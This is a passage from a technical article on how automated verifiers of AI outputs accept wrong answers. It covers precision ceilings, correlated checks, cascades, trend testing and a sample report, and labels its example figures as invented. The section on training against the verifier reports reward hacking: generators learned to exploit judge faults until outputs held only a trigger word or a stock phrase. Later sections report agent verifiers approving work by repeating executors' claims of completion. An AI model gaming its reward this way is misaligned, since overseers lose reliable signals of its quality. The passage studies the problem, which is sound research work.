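Stroebl and colleagues ran this calculation on HumanEval with four models from the Llama-3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for every model. When the penalty was high enough, the best policy was to make no attempts. At lower penalties, the best limit varied a lot between models, because the share of wrong programs rose steeply with more attempts for some and slowly for others. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason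 for this difference.

Real benchmarks have a similar mix of easy and hard problems. Llama-3-8B solves MATH problems in 27% of attempts on average, according to Iyengar. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. With many more attempts, the model produces at least one correct answer on 98% of the problems, but choosing its most common answer, a simple substitute for a verifier, gets only about 43% right.

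### Why the strictest thresholds set the ceiling

A verifier that gives scores can get around the limit because a stricter threshold can raise precision. How far precision can rise depends on the highest-scoring outputs. The survey *Checking the Checkers* cites a proof of this from *ROC-n-reroll*, by Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025). Their results concern repeated attempts at one problem and use the ROC curve, which plots the true pass rate against the false pass rate. The area under this curve is the AUROC.

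As the threshold gets stricter, both pass rates shrink towards zero and the system moves towards the bottom-left corner of the plot. There, *t*/*f* approaches the slope of the curve, so

highest possible odds = *a*/(1 − *a*) × slope of the ROC curve at zero false passes.

If some correct outputs score higher than every wrong one, the ROC curve starts above zero and precision can reach 100%. The rest of the curve affects AUROC but not the maximum precision.

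Two verifiers with the same AUROC can therefore have very different ceilings. In this invented example, each verifier splits 100 correct and 100 wrong answers into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, with random order within each group.

| | Verifier E | Verifier F |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, high / low | 50 / 50 | 100 / 0 |
| Wrong answers, high / low | 0 / 100 | 50 / 50 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
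| Precision if only high scores pass | 100% | 67% |
| Average attempts needed | 4 | 1.33 |

Verifier E recognises half of the correct answers with certainty but can't separate the rest from the errors. Verifier F recognises half of the errors with certainty but can't separate the rest from correct answers, as it would if it caught every surface error and no coherent ones. No threshold raises the share of correct answers among those F accepts above 67%, because the mixture of correct answers and errors is the same throughout its top-scoring group.

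F would do better than E in a test with few attempts. At an average of 1.33 attempts, F reaches 67% and E reaches 56%. E overtakes F only at stricter thresholds, where the system has to draw more answers before one passes.

Dorner and colleagues prove that such early results can't settle the question in general. Even if the ROC curve has the usual concave shape and precision is still rising at the largest budget tested, precision could stop improving there or eventually become perfect. In one of their experiments, Qwen3-1.7B answered a single GSM8K question repeatedly, and different verifiers gave similar accuracy with few attempts but clearly different accuracy with many.

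They also compared rejection sampling with best-of-*N*, which draws a fixed number of answers and returns the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling was more accurate for the same average number of attempts, but both methods approached the same maximum accuracy. Switching between them therefore can't compensate for errors that score as high as the best correct answers.

The part of the curve that sets the ceiling is the hardest to measure. If a study tests a verifier on 100 errors, the lowest false pass rate it can observe above zero is 1%, which occurs when the verifier passes just one of them. A deployed system that tries hundreds of answers may operate at a far lower rate, where the study has no data.

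### Repeating the check

Another way to reduce false acceptance is to check each output several times and accept it only if it passes every check. If the checks were independent, five checks that each pass 30% of errors would together accept 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of them. But an error that passes one check is more likely to pass the next, particularly when the checks come from the same model or model family.

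The theoretical paper *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* works out how much this matters. It assumes that the probability of acceptance, which varies from error to error, follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Let ρ be the correlation between two verdicts on the same error. An error that has already passed *j* checks then passes the next with probability

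(*f*(1 − ρ) + *j*ρ) / (1 − ρ + *j*ρ).

With *f* = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3, the probability that an error passes a check, given that it passed all the earlier ones, is 30% at the first check, 51% at the second, 62% at the third, 69% at the fourth and 74% at the fifth. The probability rises because each check removes the errors that are easier to catch, leaving mostly convincing ones for the later checks. Multiplying the five probabilities gives a 4.9% chance that an error passes every check, about 20 times the 0.24% expected if the checks were independent.

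The next table applies this to a generator that is right half the time and a verifier that never rejects a correct output.

| Checks, all of which must accept | Precision if independent | Precision with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

These figures are theoretical. The paper tests its estimation methods only on simulated data and doesn't measure a real verifier, so the 95.3% illustrates the effect of a moderate correlation and doesn't predict any system's reliability. The first row is the same in both columns, so a test with one check per output can't reveal the correlation. Two verdicts on each error are enough to estimate it.

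If a verifier accepts some errors on every check, repeating the check cannot raise precision to 100%. When a share *a* of outputs is correct and the verifier always accepts a share *b* of the incorrect ones, precision cannot exceed *a*/(*a* + (1 − *a*)*b*). With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1, the limit is about 91%.

Extra checks can also reduce precision if the verifier sometimes rejects correct outputs. Suppose half the outputs are correct and each has a 90% chance of passing any check, independently of the others. Among the errors, 5% always pass and the rest each have a 26% chance of passing any check. Precision rises from 75% with one check to 92% with four, then falls to 87% with ten and 71% with twenty, because the checks keep removing correct outputs but not the errors that always pass.

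#### Majority votes

A majority vote rejects fewer correct outputs than a rule requiring every check to accept, but it accepts a wrong output when most checks make the same mistake. According to Iyengar, a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight model judges, so a majority vote would accept them.

Adding votes lowers the highest precision that resampling can reach if the false pass rate rises by a larger factor than the true pass rate. Suppose each correct answer has a 90% chance of a positive verdict, while 40% of wrong answers have a 70% chance and the other 60% have a 5% chance. One vote gives a true pass rate of 90% and a false pass rate of 31%. With very many votes, the majority accepts every correct answer and all the wrong answers that had a 70% chance. The true pass rate rises to 100%, a factor of 1.11, and the false pass rate rises to 40%, a factor of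 1.29. For a generator that is right half the time, precision falls from 74% to 71%.

Iyengar found that real model judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A higher false pass rate alone doesn't make the extra votes harmful, because they may benefit correct answers even more than wrong ones.

### Cascades that save money

Some systems don't discard rejected answers but pass them to a more expensive model. A cheap model, called the student, answers every question, and a verifier decides which answers to deliver and which to replace. (This arrangement is also called a cascade, though it differs from a series of checks.) A false rejection then costs money, while a false acceptance still gives the user a wrong answer. If the expensive model is wrong on a share *e* of the questions it receives,

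delivered error = (1 − *a*)*f* + *e* × share of answers rejected.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured these quantities with Qwen2.5 models of different sizes as students and OpenAI models as verifiers. With GPT-4o mini as the verifier on GSM8K, the false pass rate rose from 0.12 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.17) for the 0.5-billion-parameter student to 0.55 (0.44 to 0.66) for the 14-billion-parameter student. The differences among the three largest students, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, were within the margin of error.

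The rise is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' results for a different verifier. However, Rajput and colleagues didn't match the problems, so harder problems may account for some of the rise. Faulty answer keys may also account for some of it.

On difficult MATH problems with a 7-billion-parameter student, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1, a stronger verifier, reduced the false pass rate from 0.42 to about 0.05. The student was wrong on 39% of these problems, so accepted errors would make up about 16% of all answers with GPT-4o mini and 2% with GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the student's answers, more than were wrong, which implies that it rejected about 15% of the correct ones. Using it therefore means paying for an expensive replacement answer on nearly half the questions, as well as for a stronger verifier on every question.

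#### Errors that monitoring misses

Rajput and colleagues also tried to improve the student by training it on the expensive model's corrections to its rejected answers. With a 7-billion-parameter student and GPT-4o mini as the verifier, the verifier's estimate of the delivered error stayed near 3%, while the true error ranged from 14% to 32%. The true error with an untrained copy of the student stayed near 13%, so training made the system worse without changing the estimate an operator would monitor.

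The verifier's error estimate was far too low even without training, because it counts every accepted error as a correct answer. Detecting the gap between estimated and true error requires reference labels that don't depend on the verifier. The runs used a single random seed, so exactly how the true error changed is uncertain, but the gap was at least 11 points.

Even when this kind of training works, it corrects only the errors that the verifier rejects. Rajput and colleagues derive an approximate floor for the student's error rate, equal to its initial error rate times the initial false pass rate. For a student that is initially wrong 30% of the time and a verifier that initially passes 40% of those errors, the floor is 12%. They couldn't test the floor on real models, because their training didn't improve either of the students they tried it on.

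### Training against the verifier

Reinforcement learning makes false acceptance harder to tolerate because the generator can change in response to it. In a common method, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. If the verifier makes random mistakes, a correct answer earns *t* on average and a wrong one earns *f*. Training still favours correct answers whenever *t* is larger than *f*, so random mistakes mostly slow learning.

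*Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B was less robust and collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed. False acceptance also seems to do somewhat more damage than false rejection. In a programming experiment with *t* − *f* fixed at 0.3, the score was 14.6 when most of the errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

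Verifier errors do much more harm when the generator can learn to trigger them. Suppose a verifier accepts any answer containing a certain phrase, and only 1% of wrong answers contain it at first, so the initial false pass rate from this fault is 1%. An answer with the phrase always earns the reward, whereas an attempt to solve a hard problem usually doesn't, so training favours the phrase. Once every answer contains it, the false pass rate is 100%.

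The survey reports something close to this in controlled arithmetic tasks. When a verifier wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a clean reward. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect. In another experiment, a model judge tended to accept answers that began with a stock phrase, and by the end 94% of the generator's outputs consisted only of the words "Thought Process:". The false pass rate measured before training can't distinguish such faults from harmless random mistakes.

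Coherent errors could belong to either kind. A generator might learn a persuasive style of writing that works on many problems, but a misreading of one problem is hard to reuse on others. The closest evidence that generators learn such a style is Wen and colleagues' disputed experiment with human evaluators. According to the survey, no study has directly measured, during reinforcement learning, whether a changing generator produces more exploitable false passes than a fixed test set would suggest.

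#### A natural case in code

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tested the effect of real faults in a widely used set of tests. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 MBPP tasks, separately with two rewards. One reward used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 extra tests per task. Each reward had five training runs of 400 steps, with the same model and tasks.

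The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new tasks the model trained with the extra tests was only 0.20 points better than the one trained with the original tests. The one-sided 95% upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points set in advance as the largest difference that would be treated as unimportant.

The extra tests are also an imperfect reference. An audit of all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones found that 47.57% were actually wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). The model had therefore received substantial reward for faulty code. But the share of false passes didn't grow during training, even when training continued to twice its original length, and the model already wrote the same wrong programs before training.

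The weak tests thus rewarded mistakes the model was already making and gave it no general trick to learn, which may be why they did so little damage. However, none of the models tested had more than 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model might find gaps in the tests that these models did not find.

The study also found a way to locate the faults before training that takes little compute. Its audit sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count correlated strongly (0.80) with the amount of false reward each task later produced, so a team could use it to choose which tests to repair first.

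## Deciding and reporting whether the verifier keeps pace

Keeping pace can mean two things. A company that upgrades its generator but not its verifier wants to know whether the old verifier accepts more errors from each new generator. To find out whether verification in general is falling behind, someone has to compare each year's best verifier with that year's generators. The answers can differ because an old verifier may accept more errors from new generators while newer verifiers catch them.

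### Two questions, one table

A team can answer both questions with one table if it tests every year's verifier on every year's errors. These invented figures are false pass rates on coherent errors.

| | 2024 generator | 2025 generator | 2026 generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 verifier | 30% | 42% | 55% |
| 2025 verifier | 22% | 32% | 44% |
| 2026 verifier | 15% | 23% | 33% |

Each row follows a frozen verifier as the generators improve. The 2024 verifier's false acceptance rate rises sharply, from 30% to 55%. The diagonal pairs each year's verifier with that year's generator, and there the rate rises only from 30% to 33%. The generators' progress added 25 percentage points, and the verifiers' progress removed 22 of them.

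A common mistake is to judge whether verifiers keep pace by reading down a column, which shows only how newer verifiers do on the same set of errors. If a team tests each new verifier on its archive of 2024 errors, the false pass rate falls from 30% to 15%, but the 2026 verifier still accepts a third of the errors that the current generator makes.

Zhou and colleagues kept each verifier fixed, so their results fill in rows and leave the diagonal open. Measuring the diagonal takes some extra care:

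- The team has to choose each year's best verifier on separate data. If it tries ten verifiers on the test errors and reports the lowest rate, part of that low rate is luck.
- A newer verifier may have seen old problems and their answers in training, so the problems should be more recent than its training data.
- The best verifier and the best generator often come from the same developer. Those pairings need their own line in the results, because an own-model effect could look like a failure to keep pace.
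- Companies withdraw old models. An old verifier that is no longer available can't judge new errors, so a frozen verifier should be one whose weights the team can store.

### Fitting a trend

Suppose a team tests a frozen verifier on coherent errors from six generators, released half a year apart.

| Years since the first generator | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False pass rate | 50% | 57% | 52% | 62% | 59% | 68% |

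An ordinary straight-line fit gives a rise of 6.1 points a year. Its 95% interval is

slope ± *t** × *s* / √Σ(*x* − *x̄*)²,

where *x* is the time in years, *s* is the typical distance of the points from the line (3.8 points here) and *t** depends on the number of generators. For six generators *t** is 2.78, and the interval runs from 1.0 to 11.1 points a year. The verifier is almost certainly getting worse, but the speed is very uncertain.

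With only the generators released at 0, 1 and 2 years, the fitted rise is 4.5 points a year and the interval runs from −14 to 23. Three generators give hardly any information about how far generators fall from the line, so *t** rises to 12.7. Collecting more errors from the same three generators wouldn't help much.

Percentage points work poorly near the extremes here too, so a study with very high or very low rates should model the log of the odds of acceptance:

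log odds = problem baseline + generator's own deviation + β × years.

The odds are then multiplied by e^β each year. Leaving out the generator's own deviation is a serious error, because the model then treats thousands of verdicts from only six generators as independent evidence about the trend. Resampling whole problems doesn't fix this, since every resample contains the same six generators. A study can report the intervals from both the fit and the resampling, and rely on the wider one.

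The diagonal gains only one entry a year, so for a long time there will be too few to fit a trend. A more realistic test is whether the false acceptance rate has risen by more than a set margin since a baseline year. A small study will often fail to detect a real rise, so a claim that verifiers have kept pace needs an upper bound on the rise that is below the margin. In the table of years, the diagonal rises by 3 percentage points. With 400 independent errors per cell, the one-sided 95% upper bound on that rise is about 8 points. This would support the claim if the margin were 10 points, but the result would be inconclusive if the margin were 5.

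### Splitting a rise into its causes

How a team should respond to a rise in the pooled false pass rate depends on whether a larger share of the generator's errors are coherent or the verifier has become worse at rejecting coherent errors. Both happened in the invented example in which the pooled rate rose from 15% to 47%. Between the earlier and the later generator, the coherent share of errors rose from 20% to 70%, and the false pass rate on coherent errors rose from 55% to 65%. The rate on surface errors stayed at 5%.

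Write *w* for the coherent share, *c* and *s* for the false pass rates on coherent and surface errors, and 0 and 1 for the earlier and later generator. Then

rise = (*w*₁ − *w*₀)(*c*₀ − *s*₀) + *w*₁(*c*₁ − *c*₀) + (1 − *w*₁)(*s*₁ − *s*₀).

When weighted by the later generator's mix, worse rejection of coherent errors contributes 7 points, as before, and the changed mix contributes the other 25 (0.5 × 50).

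The verifier always accepted more than half of the coherent errors, but the earlier generator's many surface errors hid this. The 25-point difference therefore doesn't mean that the verifier has deteriorated, and restoring its old performance is the wrong goal. It needs a way to catch the errors it has always missed, such as running tests, checking a step formally or using a verifier from another family. If none of these is available, people have to review some of the accepted outputs.

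How urgent this is depends on the number of errors as well as the rate at which the verifier accepts them. If the earlier generator is right 50% of the time and the later one 90%, then 1,000 outputs from each contain 500 and 100 errors. The verifier accepts 75 of the 500 and 47 of the 100. The number of coherent errors also falls, from 100 to 70. Users therefore see fewer wrong answers, although the verifier is about three times as likely to accept any given error.

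The 7 points warrant an investigation because something about the coherent errors or the verifier's response to them has changed. The labels are worth checking first, since mislabeled answers could explain the whole rise from 55% to 65%. This would happen if a quarter of the later generator's supposed coherent errors were actually correct and the verifier accepted 95% of those. If the labels are accurate, the team can retune the threshold to see whether the verifier has just become more lenient. Reading the accepted errors for a new kind of mistake is worthwhile only after both checks.

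A small study can't reliably detect the 7-point difference. With 100 errors from each generator, only 20 of the earlier one's are coherent, and the margin of error on the difference is about ±17 points. With 400 coherent errors from each, the margin falls to about ±5 points, but the earlier generator would have to make 2,000 errors to produce that many.

### A decision rule fixed in advance

A team that sees the results first can almost always find a reason to keep its verifier. It could drop an awkward generator or decide that 24% is close enough to 20%. To prevent this, it should write down the following before it collects any verdicts:

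1. The highest false pass rate it will tolerate on the hard subset, and the rule that selects that subset. The precision the system needs determines this limit.
2. The lowest true pass rate it will tolerate. Without this, a verifier that rejects everything would pass.
3. The generators, the sample size, and whether the threshold stays frozen.
4. What it will do if the verifier passes, fails, or falls in between.

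The verifier passes if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its false pass rate is below the limit and the one-sided 95% lower bound on its true pass rate is above the minimum. It fails if the one-sided 95% lower bound on its false pass rate is above the limit or the one-sided 95% upper bound on its true pass rate is below the minimum. Otherwise the result is undecided.

For a limit of 20%, this is how many coherent errors a verifier may accept and still pass, if the errors are independent.

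| Coherent errors tested | Most it may accept | Chance of passing if its real rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 (10%) | 62% |
| 100 | 13 (13%) | 88% |
| 200 | 30 (15%) | 99% |
| 400 | 66 (16.5%) | over 99% |

The rule often fails good verifiers in small studies. With 50 errors, a verifier whose true false-acceptance rate is half the limit still has a 38% chance of failing. But comparing the measured rate itself with the limit would be too lenient. A verifier that really accepts 25% of coherent errors would then have a 26% chance of passing, by accepting 10 or fewer of the 50. Under the rule, it has to accept five or fewer, and the chance of that is less than 1%.

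Repeated testing weakens the rule. If five verifiers all have a real rate of exactly 20%, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. The chance of passing also rises when a team keeps adding errors to the sample until the result looks good. The plan can allow for a second sample or several candidates, but each test then needs a stricter confidence level.

### A model report

The following report uses invented data. V was the best verifier when generator G1 came out, and W is the best one now.

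| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Questions | Is V still good enough for G3? Has the best available verifier kept pace since G1? |
| Verifiers | V and W, with versions, prompts, thresholds and output limits; no reference answer; no shared developer with any generator |
| Generators | G1, G2 and G3, with accuracies of 55%, 72% and 86% on the full problem set |
| Outputs | 300 matched problems, newer than W's training data; two wrong and two correct outputs per problem from each generator |
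| Labels | Answer key; blind review of all coherent errors and a random sample from every other group |
| Coherent errors | Two blind raters; 88% agreement for each generator; kappa 0.71, 0.76 and 0.71 |
| Invalid verdicts | 0.5%, counted as rejections |
| Limits for use with G3 | At most 32% of coherent errors accepted; at least 90% of correct outputs accepted |
| Limit for keeping pace | A rise of at most 5 points on coherent errors |

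The limit of 32% comes from a target precision of 96% for G3. The bounds in the results are one-sided at 95% and account for several outputs per problem.

| | V on G1 | V on G2 | V on G3 | W on G3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent errors accepted | 45/180 = 25% | 81/300 = 27% | 122/420 = 29% | 92/420 = 22% |
| Upper bound | 31% | 32% | 33% | 26% |
| Other errors accepted | 21/420 = 5% | 15/300 = 5% | 9/180 = 5% | 9/180 = 5% |
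| All errors accepted | 11% | 16% | 22% | 17% |
| Correct outputs accepted | 92% | 93% | 94% | 93% |
| Lower bound | 90% | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.905 | 0.885 | 0.861 | 0.881 |
| AUROC within problems, coherent errors | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

V's result on G3 is undecided. It accepted 29% of the coherent errors, which is under the limit, but the upper bound of 33% is over it. If the rate stayed at 29%, the team would need about 860 coherent errors to bring the bound down to 32%. W passes on both counts, so the team can switch to W.

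The best available verifier has also kept pace. V accepted 25% of G1's coherent errors, and W accepted 22% of G3's. The upper bound on the change is a rise of 4 percentage points, within the 5 allowed.

V's pooled false pass rate doubled from 11% to 22%, but 8 of the 11 points come from the larger share of coherent errors. On coherent errors, its false pass rate rose by 4 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 12, so the data don't establish that V has decayed. A report that gave only the pooled rate would suggest a rapid decline.

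#### Comparison with a published protocol

*Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 survey, recommends a reporting protocol for studies that train a model on a verifier's verdicts. The protocol overlaps with the model report but has a different purpose.

| | Survey's protocol | Model report |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Both rates, or Youden's J, with an interval | Both rates, with bounds |
| Whose errors | The trained model's, at the start and end of training | Successive generators', on matched problems |
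| Breakdown | By problem and category | Coherent errors and others |
| Attacks on the verifier | Adversarial probes of model judges | None |
| Training | A trusted reward alongside the training reward, several random seeds | Not applicable |
| Decision rule | None | Limits set in advance |

Measuring the verifier at the start and end of training is a short version of the frozen-verifier test that compares two stages of one model instead of two generators. In an example from the survey, a weak judge graded medical answers during training, and the share of newly credited criteria that it had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. Testing the weak judge only on the untrained model's outputs would have missed its decline.

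A study of whether verifiers keep pace shouldn't report J alone, because J, like balanced accuracy, can hide a rise in false acceptance. If V or W were to supply a training reward, the model report would need the survey's adversarial probes, because a generator might learn to exploit a weakness that none of its current errors reveal.

### Two benchmarks of current verifiers

Two benchmarks from 2026 seem to give conflicting results on whether verifiers are too lenient or too strict. In *TeamBench*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work in teams of three on software and data tasks. A planner read the requirements, an executor did the work and a verifier approved or rejected it. The researchers tried all 27 ways of assigning three models to the three roles. The verifiers approved 49.4% of the work that failed the benchmark's automatic grader (95% interval 45.9% to 52.9%) but rejected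 only 6.6% of the work that passed.

GPT-5.4 Mini approved 36% of the failing work, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 60%, and Gemini-3 Flash approved 77%. On tasks whose graders had passed an additional audit, the overall approval rate was 38.7%, so faulty graders may explain part of the 49.4%.

Missing verdicts matter even more. Of 2,025 runs, 942 produced no valid verdict. The 49.4% rate excludes these runs, so it describes only the verdicts themselves. Kim and colleagues also report a rate of 22.3% for what gets through the whole system. It counts all 942 runs as failing work that the verifier didn't approve, though some may have contained good work.

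These false acceptances aren't necessarily coherent errors, because a verifier that doesn't check the work will accept surface errors too. Haiku often approved work without looking at the evidence, and Gemini tended to repeat the executor's claim to have finished. Verification was also hard because the verifiers could read the code and the executor's test logs but couldn't run anything.

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a different skill, writing a program that judges any solution to a given task. They ran each model's program on hidden solutions, some valid and some not. The benchmark has 222 tasks and 4,993 solutions, and they tested 19 models using the same agent software.

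Every model's programs were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, they accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, accepting 67.4% of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better still when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software. Yin and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so small differences in rank may be due to chance.

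Most of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. For a task to submit a credit card application, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that checked solutions against a list of permitted operations. The list left out a harmless query that the task allowed. All nine valid solutions used that query, so the program rejected them.

Programs that reject everything also make the false pass rate look better. In a separate batch of GPT-6 Astra's programs, about a third did this. In the main test, its programs failed to reject 5.4% of invalid solutions. If a third of those programs also rejected everything, the rate among the rest would be about 8%.

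| | Kim and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | An agent that reads the finished work | A program written without seeing the test solutions |
| Invalid work | The agents' own failures | Constructed errors and attacks |
| Invalid work not rejected | 49.4% | 3.7% to 20.8% |
| Valid work not accepted | 6.6% | 29.8% to 78.9% |

The results are compatible because the two kinds of verifier make opposite errors. An agent that reads finished work tends to approve it unless it notices a fault, so careless checking leads to false acceptance. A program approves a solution only if it meets every condition the program's author wrote, so one unnecessary condition can make it reject every valid solution. The survey finds the same pattern across other studies: model judges mostly err by accepting, and tests written by models mostly err by rejecting. The experiments also used different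 models, with small, inexpensive ones in the team experiment.

Neither benchmark shows whether verifiers keep pace. The programs by GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score 22.2, 46.6 and 62.1, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. This is clear progress, but all three were tested on the same fixed set of errors, so the scores correspond to a single column of the table of years. The team experiment uses the generators' own errors, but its models all come from about the same time.

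### When experts graded the accepted proofs

Research mathematics usually has no answer key, so experts have to supply the labels. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe such a case at Google DeepMind in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025, they ran Aletheia, a research agent built on the Gemini Deep Think model, on 700 Erdős problems that an online database listed as open. Aletheia, which includes a verifier that assesses proofs in ordinary prose, returned 212 answers as potentially correct.

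Mathematicians then graded these answers. They set aside 12 as ambiguous and found 137 of the other 200 fundamentally flawed. The remaining 63 were technically correct, but in 50 of these Aletheia had solved a version of the problem that Erdős didn't intend, often a trivial one. Precision was therefore 31.5% if those 50 count as correct and 6.5% if they don't.

Formal proof would help with only one of these problems. In a discussion archived by the Lean community (2026), Joseph Myers argued that having AI systems formalize their own work could help separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 correct ones, but would do little to show whether a proved result was interesting. Epoch AI's later set of Erdős problems states every conjecture in Lean, so whoever writes a statement has to settle its intended meaning before a model attempts a proof.

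The low precision doesn't by itself mean the verifier was poor, because very few of the answers were likely to be right. To find its false pass rate, we would need to know how many of the other 488 answers were wrong, and nobody graded those. If all 488 were wrong, the verifier accepted 137 of 625 wrong answers, or 22%. If some were right, or if Aletheia gave no answer to some problems, the rate was higher. These figures count one final answer per problem and leave out the 12 ambiguous ones.

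Grading a small random sample of the rejected answers would have narrowed this down. If Aletheia had answered every problem and experts had found that 50 randomly chosen rejected answers were all wrong, they could be 95% confident that at most 6% of the 488 rejected answers, or about 28, were correct. The false pass rate would then be between 22% and 23%. The true pass rate would remain much less certain, anywhere from 69% to 100%, because 28 wrongly rejected proofs is a large number compared with the 63 correct proofs the verifier accepted.
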